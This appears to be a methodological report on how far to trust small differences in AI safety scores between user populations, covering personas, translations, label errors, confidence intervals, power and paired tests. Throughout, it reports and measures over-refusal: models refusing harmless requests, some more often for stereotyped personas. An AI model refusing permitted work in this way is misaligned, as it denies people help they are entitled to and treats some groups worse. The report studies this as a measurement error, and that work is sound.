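# How far to trust small differences in AI safety scores between user populations

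## What a safety gap between user populations is

A language model can respond more safely to some people than to others. To measure this, researchers send the model test prompts on behalf of two user populations, which are groups of people who share a trait such as language, age, education or country. They then label each response safe or unsafe. Each population's safety score is the percentage of responses labelled safe, and the safety gap is the difference between the two scores in percentage points.

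In an invented example, a tester puts 300 harmful requests to a model for group A and a separate 300 for group B. The model responds safely to 285 of A's requests (95 percent) and 276 of B's (92 percent). The safety gap is three percentage points, or nine responses.

Scores of 95 and 92 could have several explanations. The model may treat group B worse, or B's 300 requests may have been harder. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so it might do better on the same requests in another run. The labels usually come from a judge model, a second language model that marks responses safe or unsafe, and it may misread the way B's members write. If the tester used a persona (a short text that tells the model who the user is) instead of real people, the model may have reacted to a stereotype in that text. B's members may also write in a language that the model handles badly in general,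 including on safety.

The explanation for a safety gap matters because some authors read such gaps as failures of alignment generalization. Alignment training teaches a model to behave safely on some inputs and for some users, and generalization is how far that behaviour carries over to other inputs and users.

### Safe responses and refusals

The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines to help. Refusing a harmful request counts as safe, though other responses can also be safe. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect safety score despite being useless. When a model refuses a harmless request, researchers count it as an error called over-refusal.

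Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with downloadable weights. Judge models sorted each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe response (100 percent minus the safety score, in the terms used here). Across the 21 models the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, so knowing one gives practically no information about the other. Four of the models, on a test set called OR-Bench, show how far apart they can lie:

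| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts with an unsafe response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

From one version of a model to the next, one of the two scores can improve while the other gets worse. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also more often refused legitimate ones. Both scores can also improve, and Anthropic (2026) reported that in a similar test Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3 percent of harmful requests, up from 66.6 percent for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9 percent of permitted ones, up from 88.7 percent.

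To interpret the invented gap, we also need each group's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Suppose the same model wrongly refuses 10 percent of A's harmless requests and 2 percent of B's. Then it is more cautious with group A in general, and A's members get three points of extra safety but lose a good deal of help. If the over-refusal rates are equal, general caution toward A doesn't explain the gap.

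### Four comparisons that share a name

Authors use "population gap" and similar phrases for at least four comparisons, and the gap measured in one comparison does not estimate the gap in another.

Most readers probably have real users in mind: what a model tells elderly people, say, against what it tells young adults. Measuring this takes conversations from both groups, whose members will ask about different things in different words. It also takes a decision about what "safe" means for a given person. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, studied financial and health advice from three models. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances scored the advice at 5 on a seven-point safety scale. Evaluators who did know them gave the identical responses a 3. A model could therefore send everybody the same words and still be less safe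 for some of them. (The study used written user profiles, so it bears on how to score safety more than on the size of any gap in actual use.)

Testing with personas costs much less than testing with real users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. This is a gap in over-refusal, whereas *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests, using prompts built from court judgments with statements of the user's identity added.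 In the US version, OpenAI's GPT-4o was safer for White users than for non-White users, with a 95 percent interval of 2.7 to 6.5 points for the gap. The interval for the gap between men and women was −1.6 to 3.5 points, so there may have been no gap.

In a comparison between languages, the prompt changes too. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, had a language model translate English test prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A gap measured on translated prompts can come from the translation, or from the model's or the judge's weaker command of the language. A gap between languages is also not quite a gap between populations, since many Thai speakers write to models in English.

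The last comparison is between groups that harmful content is about, who need not be users. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata, a model built for India, gave unsafe responses to 8.99 percent of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any of their models. The mix of prompts can create a gap between such groups even when a model treats them the same. For example, a model might refuse 80 percent of toxic prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60 percent of the prompts about one group are toxic and 50 percent of those about another, the model will refuse 50 percent of prompts about the first group and 42.5 percent of those about the second. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by giving every group the same mix, which changed refusal rates by up to 2.16 points in one model, most of a three-point gap.

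### Noise and bias

How much of the difference between 285 and 276 could be chance? The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score $p$ based on $n$ independent yes-or-no results, and for the difference between two separate scores:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

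The standard error is 1.3 points for group A, 1.6 for group B, and 2.0 for the gap. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. If the study were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. This interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no gap, and equally compatible with a gap of six points.

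Charts often show a narrower range. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors, for error bars* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that AI companies commonly draw bars of one standard error to each side. Such a bar has only about a 68 percent chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so. The bar for the invented gap would run from 1 to 5 points and appear to rule out a gap of zero.

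Power is the probability that a study detects a gap of a stated size if the gap exists. Suppose the true scores really are 95 and 92. With 300 requests per group, the interval would exclude zero only about 32 percent of the time. And it could do so only when the observed gap came out at roughly 3.9 points or more, so a study of this size that does "find" the three-point gap will overstate it. (How many prompts would be enough is a matter for a later section.)

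The chance variation has two main sources. Prompt noise comes from which prompts the tester chose, and run noise comes from the model answering the same prompt differently each time. Run noise alone can be large. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. More data reduces both kinds of noise. With 3,000 requests per group instead of 300, and the same scores, the standard error of the gap falls from 2.0 points to 0.6, and the interval narrows to 1.8–4.2 points.

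Bias is an error that pushes the estimate in one direction however much data there is. Suppose the model responds safely to 285 requests from each group, but the judge marks nine of B's safe responses as unsafe because of B's grammar. The scores are 95 and 92 again. Ten times the data would then give a narrow interval far from zero, even though the model responds safely equally often to both groups. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, because the same judge would make the same mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark (a fixed test set with a scoring rule) can return the same score every time and still miss part of what it should measure.

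Noise is the easier of the two to deal with, yet most benchmark papers do not report it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. It narrowed these to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark, which 29 expert reviewers coded. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure covers benchmarks of every kind, only 8.1 percent of which were about alignment, and excludes tests that companies release without peer review. It is therefore a fair description of academic practice up to 2024 but a rougher guide to safety testing now.

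### Four claims of rising strength

An author who reports 95 against 92 may be claiming any of the following:

1. The scores differed on these prompts.
2. They would differ on similar prompts.
3. They differ for real people in these populations.
4. Alignment training failed to generalize from one population to the other.

The claim about these prompts is simple arithmetic if it only counts stored responses. If it describes how the model behaves on the prompts, it is subject to run noise, so the tester has to run each prompt several times. It also depends on the judge's labels, as do all the claims after it.

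Generalizing from the tested prompts to similar ones adds prompt noise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish "benchmark accuracy" (performance on a fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on all potential questions like them). Their evaluation covered 22 models on three benchmarks. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. The invented result shows why. If the model always gives the same response to a given request, every repetition produces scores of 95 and 92, so the difference on these 600 requests is certain. But the standard error of the difference for similar requests is still 2.0 points.

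That calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample from a larger pool, which is uncommon. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3 percent relied entirely on readily available data. For a set built that way, it is hard to say which prompts count as "similar", and the interval does not account for that uncertainty.

The added uncertainty in the claim about real people is mostly bias, which testing more prompts with the same persona will not reduce. A persona may be a caricature. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may exaggerate the results, and that measuring effects on actual users was outside the scope of their work. Few people state their education or religion before asking for something, and the mix of requests will differ between two populations. Bias can also hide a gap. Kempermann and colleagues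 showed that raters who see only the text can miss a danger to a particular person, so equal scores on a set of prompts do not rule out a gap between real users.

The claim about alignment training is causal, so the final scores of 95 and 92 are not enough to support it. Suppose the model had scored 70 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B before any alignment training. Training then added 25 points for A and 32 for B, and the gap shrank from ten points to three. An author who saw only the final scores might report that safety training had failed to reach group B, when it had done more for B than for A. Yoon and colleagues criticize studies that compare languages on a single aligned model for this reason, because such a comparison cannot separate the effect of alignment from pre-existing gaps in ability. They instead compared each aligned model with a copy whose refusal mechanism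 they had removed.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in the languages it covers connect only weakly to the internal patterns that the model uses for safety in English. It describes this evidence as correlational, which is not enough by itself to settle whether safety training generalized incompletely. Varying the training tests this more directly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that alignment in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safety carried over better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. That is good evidence of incomplete generalization across languages, but it has little bearing on a gap between, say, older and younger people who write in the same language.

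## Representing each population in the test

The requests in the invented example had to come from somewhere. A tester can attach a persona to each request, translate the requests into another language, or collect what members of the two populations really sent to a model. Each method keeps some things equal between the groups and lets others vary:

| Method | Equal for both groups | What can distort the gap |
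| --- | --- | --- |
| Personas | The request and its wording | Caricature and irrelevant details in the persona |
| Translated prompts | The intended meaning of the request | Translation errors, and the model's or judge's weaker command of the language |
| Records of real users | The model | Different requests from each group, and mistakes about who belongs to which |

### The 2024 biography study

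Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a refusal rate of almost 11 percent for less educated non-native speakers. This result is now historical, because the three models they tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) date from early 2024. They first posted the study in June 2024, and it appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. The test had 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They ran each experiment four times and counted any response that endorsed none of the answer choices as a refusal.

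The high refusal rate occurred only with Claude and only for less educated foreigners. Claude refused 3.01 percent of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77 percent from highly educated foreigners, both close to its rate with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners slightly less often than they refused users with no biography.

In the main experiment, one biography represented each combination of education and English proficiency. The less educated non-native speaker was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who fishes, repairs old cars and listens to folk music. The highly educated native speaker was Dr. Sharon Williams, a Boston neuroscientist who plays the violin. These two differ in much more than schooling and English, and some of Claude's refusals mentioned the irrelevant details. Claude declined to say when ovulation usually occurs, partly because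 the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music.

The study's other experiments show how much results can change with a different biography of the same kind of user. Llama 3 answered 67.4 percent of the science questions correctly for one highly educated American and 89.1 percent for another. The lower score was below the 74.3 percent for a *less* educated American in the same experiment. Poole-Dayan and colleagues saw no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, but a 22-point gap within one group makes it hard to treat any single biography as representative of that group.

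The paper also doesn't explain how its chi-square tests handled the repeated runs. Four runs of 817 questions yield 3,268 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to 3,268 different questions would. One result suggests that the tests counted each repeat as a separate answer. Claude scored 82.19 percent on TruthfulQA for a highly educated Chinese man and 78.17 percent with no biography, and the paper marks this difference as p < 0.01 (if there were no real difference, one this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time). With 817 answers on each side, p is about 0.04, and getting it below 0.01 would take roughly 1,300 answers per side, which is more than the number of questions.

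Counting answers this way overstates the evidence for small differences. It hardly matters for the largest ones, such as Claude's drop on the science questions from 95.6 percent with no biography to 69.3 percent when the biography described a less educated Iranian. A paired analysis, which the next section explains, could legitimately recover some precision because every persona got the same questions.

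### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 gave newer models descriptions of the user, though neither repeated the original questions and biographies.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether a model reacts to a user's identity or to the user stating it. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 prompts drawn from Wikipedia text about gender, race, religion and politics. In one version, the user claimed to be a Black man and a sales executive. In another, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English. The refusal rate rose when the user stated an identity and fell close to zero when the user wrote in dialect. A tester could therefore report a gap in either direction for "Black users", depending on how the prompt signalled the group. However, each signal was a single sentence, and the dialect sentence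 began with "Yo", so the models may have reacted to its informality.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built 2,700 user profiles by combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Each trait appears with many combinations of the others, so its measured effect doesn't depend on one invented person. They put the profiles before political survey questions and measured the stance of the models' answers. In Claude Haiku 5.5, stated ideology accounted for 17.6 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. In GPT-6 Luna, it accounted for 10.2 percent. Race, gender, age and education each accounted for at most 0.7 percent in either model.

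That is some evidence that current models react weakly to demographic labels, but it concerns political stance, and refusals could follow a different pattern. Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of the prompts with biographies at the first attempt, but that rate covers all profiles and doesn't show the gap between any two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 percent even after retries, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left it out of the biography analysis. It failed more often for conservative profiles than for liberal ones, so a tester who simply dropped the failures would compare the two groups on different questions.

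Whether a current Claude model would still refuse Alexei three times as often as an anonymous user remains open.

### Persona against model and task

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the persona matters compared with everything else in a test. It covered 15 personas (varied by gender, race, religion and disability), 16 models with downloadable weights, three tasks and nine prompt wordings. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. All three are legitimate requests, so every refusal was an over-refusal. Running every combination was impractical, so each text was tested with ten randomly drawn combinations of persona and wording, about 127,000 prompts per model.

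The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from zero for Qwen2.5-32B to 87 percent for Llama2-13B. The average across models was 14.7 percent on that task and 1.4 percent on the sentence-logic task. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

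The preprint concluded that persona effects "have been overestimated", but this claim is missing from the abstract of the version published two months later. The ranking doesn't really support the claim, because it describes what explains refusals across 16 very different models. A safety gap usually concerns a single model, where differences between models play no part. A persona effect can therefore rank low and still produce a gap of several points in the model someone uses.

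The study is more useful for choosing what to compare. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 14.7 percent for a Black persona, 12.3 percent for a White one and 4.3 percent for "a man". The Black persona's rate was ten points above the rate for "a man" but 2.3 points above the White persona's, so most of the ten-point gap seems to come from mentioning race at all. A baseline with no persona can mislead in the same way. On the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused 13.2 percent of prompts with a persona and almost none without, so nearly any persona would have looked disadvantaged by comparison.

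The response format can also hide a gap between populations. The same Gemma model refused 40 percent of offensiveness prompts when it could answer freely, but almost none when it was told to give only a label. With so few refusals, no persona's refusal rate could be much higher than another's.

All these numbers may be a poor guide to how models treat actual users. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list a model's inability to adopt the persona among its reasons for refusing, which suggests that the persona was a role for the model to play. A model may refuse to play a Black person and yet treat Black users like anyone else.

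### One persona is a sample of one

Alexei is one of many biographies that could represent less educated non-native speakers. Asking the questions 10,000 times with his biography gives a very precise score for Alexei, but doesn't show how much the score would vary with other biographies.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether the choice of personas affects refusal rates. They had GPT-3.5 write biographies in sets of five per group, put them before sensitive requests and counted refusals. For requests for censored information, such as how to cheat on tests, GPT-3.5 refused more often for women than for men and more often for Asian-American personas than for other ethnic groups. But refusals of these requests also differed significantly between two sets written for the *same* group (two Black sets, and two White sets). For political requests they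 found no such difference between same-group sets. Researchers could run this check in any study, since a gap between two sets of personas for one group shows how large a gap the choice of personas can create.

The biographies also had unintended differences. Asian-American and Latino personas consistently named the country their family came from, while Black and White ones might not. A single persona can also shift its group's score. Li and colleagues scored how closely each persona's pattern of refusals matched that of conservative rather than liberal personas. Four of the five Latino personas scored between −0.28 and −0.21, and the fifth, a Cuban American, scored −0.05. Researchers who tested only one of these five could not have known whether its score was typical of the group.

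The study's gaps are probably larger than ordinary requests would produce, because it included only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some trial personas but not for all.

The cost of having few personas can be put in a formula. Suppose each possible persona for a group has its own true safety score, and that these scores have a standard deviation of $s$ points. The average over $K$ independently drawn personas then has a variance of $s^2/K$. The gap is a difference between two such averages, so the two variances add:

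$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{2s^2}{K} + \text{variance from prompt noise and run noise}$$

More prompts and more runs shrink only the second part, so the variance of the gap cannot fall below $2s^2/K$. If $s$ were 2 points, for example, the standard error of the gap would be at least $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8 points, with one persona per group. With ten per group, it would be at least 0.9 points.

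In the earlier example with 3,000 requests per group, a gap of three points had an interval of 1.8 to 4.2. If one persona represented each group and $s$ is 2, the interval for the gap between the populations is −2.7 to 8.7. Spreading the same 3,000 requests over ten personas per group narrows that interval to between 0.8 and 5.2. A study would need at least seven personas per group, even with unlimited prompts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of three points.

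Estimating $s$ requires data from several personas per group. The tester computes the variance of their scores and subtracts the part due to noise. Suppose ten personas each get their own 300 prompts, and their scores have a mean of 93 percent and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Noise alone would give a variance of about 2.2, so $s^2$ is roughly 6.3 − 2.2 = 4.1, and $s$ is about 2.

Matching personas across groups can make smaller differences detectable. The tester writes one biography, changes only the trait of interest, and repeats this with many different biographies. Whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out, leaving only the variation in the difference between them. One pair is not enough. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs that differed in education but had the same hobbies and very similar language. On the science questions, Llama 3 scored seven points higher for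 the less educated member of the American pair and eleven points lower for the less educated member of the Iranian pair. They interpret the poor results for less educated Iranians as two disadvantages compounding. That may be right, but with only one pair per country in that experiment, quirks of the biographies could have produced the same pattern.

None of this applies to an author who claims only that a model treats these particular personas differently, as Li and colleagues do. A larger $K$ doesn't make the personas less stereotyped. If one model writes a hundred clichéd biographies of villagers, the average will precisely measure how another model treats the cliché.

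### Translated prompts

Translating the prompts avoids invented biographies, and it can reveal gaps far too large to be noise. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals of 100 prompts in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused all 100 in English, but in Somali Llama refused 7 and Gemma refused 60. The cause is still uncertain. A model that only partly understands a Somali request may neither refuse it nor give usable help, so Llama's 93-point gap in refusals may overstate the gap in safety.

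Other prompts can reverse the direction. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, so English speakers lost help. Gemini refused none in either language. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, six (1.5 percent) in Swahili and eight (2 percent) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 (0.06 percent) across all nine languages. Whether a model refuses less in Swahili than in English therefore depends on the model and the prompts.

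*HealMed* also analyzes translation quality separately, as any study of a small gap needs to. If a translator softens 5 percent of the harmful requests into harmless ones, the translated set is easier, and the safety score can move by a few points with no change in the model. Bilingual readers can catch this by rating the harmfulness of each translated request without seeing the responses. They should also check whether the request sounds like something a native speaker would write. The judge model's trouble with the language is a separate problem, and a later section presents evidence on it from a ten-language government exercise.

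### Requests from real users

Real conversations are the only direct evidence of what happens to real people, but even there, a different mix of requests can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model responds safely to 99 percent of everyday requests and 85 percent of medical ones, whoever is asking. If medical requests make up 10 percent of group A's messages and 30 percent of group B's, group A scores 97.6 and group B scores 94.8, a gap of 2.8 points.

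An estimate of how often each group receives unsafe responses should include that gap, because B's members do receive more of them. To find out whether the model treats the groups differently, evaluators should reweight both to the same mix of topics, which here brings the gap to zero. Reweighting corrects only for differences that the topic categories capture. If B's medical questions were also harder than A's, some of the gap would remain after reweighting and look like unequal treatment.

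Some designs start from real prompts and vary them in controlled ways. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced 190,911 variants from 174,000 real user prompts for writing-related tasks to study non-native English. Across 34 models, misspellings in the prompts did not carry over into the responses, but weaker vocabulary and rhetoric did, and response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The study measured quality, not safety, but the same method would suit a safety test. It isolates how people write, so it leaves out all other differences between native and non-native speakers.

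Another option is to have real users enter fixed prompts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a field evaluation by Wang, Ho and Koyejo in which ChatGPT users did this. Performance fell when the model had personal information about the user, as it did in simulations with user profiles. The evaluation did not compare groups, but researchers could use the same design to do so. Every user would enter the same request, and the information the system has stored about them would replace the invented biography. Each user is still one draw from the population, so the floor of $2s^2/K$ applies here too, with $K$ now the number of users.

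### Guessing who the users are

Chat records seldom include a user's race or age, so a tester may have to infer group membership, for example from names. If mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, they shrink the gap. Let $a$ be the share of people labelled A who truly belong to A, and $b$ the same share for B. Each labelled group is a blend of the two true groups, and with only two groups the algebra gives:

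$$\text{observed gap} = (a + b - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

If 85 percent of each test sample comes from the population it is meant to represent and the rest comes from the other population, a true gap of three points appears as 2.1. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as much data.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested race classification tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is on file. Among them, 20.4 percent of White voters and 73.3 percent of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When they assigned each voter the race a tool rated most likely, every tool they tried understated the gap, by 36 to 65 percent. Weighting voters by the tools' probabilities instead understated it by 58 to 81 percent.

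Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the tools in the study, labelled only about half of the voters, and about 89 percent of those labels were correct. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger than Black voters in general. As a result, the estimated difference in average age between White and Black voters was six years larger than the true difference of 4.3 years. Filling in the missing labels with a second tool removed nearly all of that error but made the estimate of the registration gap worse.

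One method, BIRDiE, missed the gap in party registration by only 1.2 points when it used probabilities based on surname and county. BIRDiE is a statistical model that estimates race and outcome together. It assumes that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once race and place of residence are accounted for. That assumption is plausible for party registration but doubtful for a chatbot, which may be given the name and respond differently because of it.

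Labels based on writing style have the same weakness. Suppose a tester classifies users as non-native speakers by their grammar, and the model is less careful with ungrammatical requests. A native speaker typing in a hurry then gets both the wrong label and the worse treatment, so this error doesn't dilute the gap as the formula predicts, and the tester has measured a gap between grammatical and ungrammatical requests. Asking even a few hundred users which group they belong to would show how often the labels are wrong and whether the gap remains when the users' own answers replace them.

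## How many prompts and repeated runs a small gap needs

With 300 requests per group, the invented study had a 32 percent chance of detecting a true gap of three points. Researchers usually plan for an 80 percent chance, and a short calculation gives the number of prompts needed to reach it. The calculation treats the personas as fixed, so it leaves out the variance that comes from having few personas, which more prompts can't reduce.

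### Separate prompts for each group

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true safety scores as fractions, $d$ the gap between them, and $n$ the number of prompts per group, each run once. With equal groups, the earlier formula for the standard error of the gap becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A gap is significant at the 5 percent level if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For the estimate to clear the threshold 80 percent of the time, the true gap therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting $d = 2.80 \times SE$, squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

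$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{d^2} \quad \text{per group}$$

For scores of 95 and 92 percent, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and $n$ is about 1,060. That is three and a half times as many prompts as the invented study had. For scores of 80 and 77 percent, $n$ is 2,940, because a score varies more by chance the closer it is to 50 percent. Prompts needed per group, to the nearest ten:

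| Higher score | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 3,820 | 1,140 | 590 | 270 |
| 95% | 8,160 | 2,210 | 1,060 | 430 |
| 90% | 14,750 | 3,840 | 1,770 | 680 |
| 80% | 25,580 | 6,510 | 2,940 | 1,090 |

Detecting a one-point gap takes almost four times as many prompts as detecting a two-point gap. The smallest entry, 270 prompts, is the least trustworthy because a safer group scoring 98 percent would have only about five unsafe responses, and the bell curve is a poor approximation for so few. Scores close to 100 percent have their own section. For 90 percent power, 10.5 replaces 7.85, so every entry grows by a third.

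A tester with a fixed set of prompts can solve the formula for the smallest gap the set could detect. With 300 prompts per group and a score of 95 percent for the safer group, that gap is about 6.2 points.

Even very large public tests can be too small to confirm a gap of about one point. *evalci* reanalyses nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Differences of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons. This is consistent with the table, where detecting a difference between 80 and 79 percent takes 25,580 questions per group.

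Before chatbots, researchers already worried that test sets were too small to confirm differences between groups. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) considers a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is five points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Ethayarajh calculated that claiming bias with 95 percent confidence would take 11,903 examples, 3.8 times as many as the 3,160 in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose.

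That figure is too pessimistic to plan with, because Ethayarajh used a Bernstein bound, which holds whatever shape the data take, and assumed the largest possible variance. By the formula above, a five-point gap needs about 1,570 examples per group when scores are around 50 percent, where the requirement is highest. WinoBias split in half would have been just large enough for that gap, but nearly three times too small for a three-point gap. The warning therefore holds for gaps of the size this report considers.

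### The same prompts for both groups

If the tester puts every prompt to the model on behalf of both groups, they can make a paired comparison, which is usually much more sensitive than an unpaired one. Each prompt has one of four outcomes: both groups get a safe response, neither does, only A does, or only B does. The gap depends only on the prompts where just one group gets a safe response. If only A gets one on 7 percent of prompts and only B on 4 percent, the gap is three points, regardless of how many of the other 89 percent are safe for both groups.

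The standard test for such data is McNemar's, which compares the number of prompts on which only A got a safe response with the number on which only B did. The test statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose the invented scores, 285 and 276 safe responses, had come from the same 300 prompts. If only A got a safe response on 12 prompts and only B on 3, the statistic is 81/15 = 5.4, and the gap is significant. If the counts were 20 and 11, it is 81/31 = 2.6, and the gap is not. Both cases produce scores of 95 and 92, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which one occurred. That is a good reason to publish the results for each prompt. (When few prompts differ, an exact version of the test is safer. The *evalci* library switches to it below 25 differing prompts, and for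 12 against 3 it gives p = 0.035.)

For planning, let $D$ be the share of prompts on which the groups' results differ. The result on each prompt, A minus B, is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is $D - d^2$. If there were no gap, the variance would be just $D$, and McNemar's test sets its threshold on that assumption. Both versions therefore appear in the sample size:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

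To detect a three-point gap, a tester needs about 430 prompts if the groups differ on 5 percent of them, and 870 if they differ on 10 percent. Each prompt now produces two responses, so 430 prompts produce 860, compared with about 2,120 for two separate sets of 1,060 prompts.

Pairing needs fewer prompts because a prompt that is hard for the model with one group tends to be hard with the other. If the model's responses to A and B were independent, scores of 95 and 92 would mean that the results differed on 12.2 percent of prompts, and the formula would again give 1,060. $D$ can't be smaller than the gap, so a three-point gap needs at least 260 prompts. Pairing also rules out the possibility that B scored lower because its requests were harder. It is easy to do with personas, and it works with translations to the extent that the translated request is the same request, but records of real users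 rarely allow it.

$D$ is unknown before the study. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues recommend estimating it from earlier paired results. On a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, the rate at which two models agreed on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the rate at which they agreed on the final test. A pilot with one or two hundred prompts would also give an estimate of $D$ here, though a less precise one.

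A team without a pilot can estimate $D$ using a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model's own score. By this rule, $D$ is roughly 5 percent at a score of 95 and 16 percent at a score of 80, so a three-point gap needs about 430 prompts at the higher score and 1,400 at the lower. Wang's data come from tests of correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and each pair is two different models. One model's results might differ less often between two personas than two models' results do, so a pilot should replace this first guess.

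### Prompts that come in families

The formulas so far treat every prompt as an independent draw. Safety test sets often break this assumption because their writers reword one request ten ways or base several requests on one scenario. If the model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences. The tester takes each prompt's deviation from the average score, adds up the deviations within each family (a "cluster"), and only then squares:

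$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the score of prompt $i$ minus the average over all $n$ prompts, and $c$ runs over the clusters. If scores within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up and the result is larger than the ordinary standard error. The result is about the same as the ordinary standard error when the scores within a cluster are unrelated, because their deviations partly cancel.

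Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Anyone who translates 250 requests into ten languages could likewise understate the standard error of the overall score by treating the 2,500 prompts as independent.

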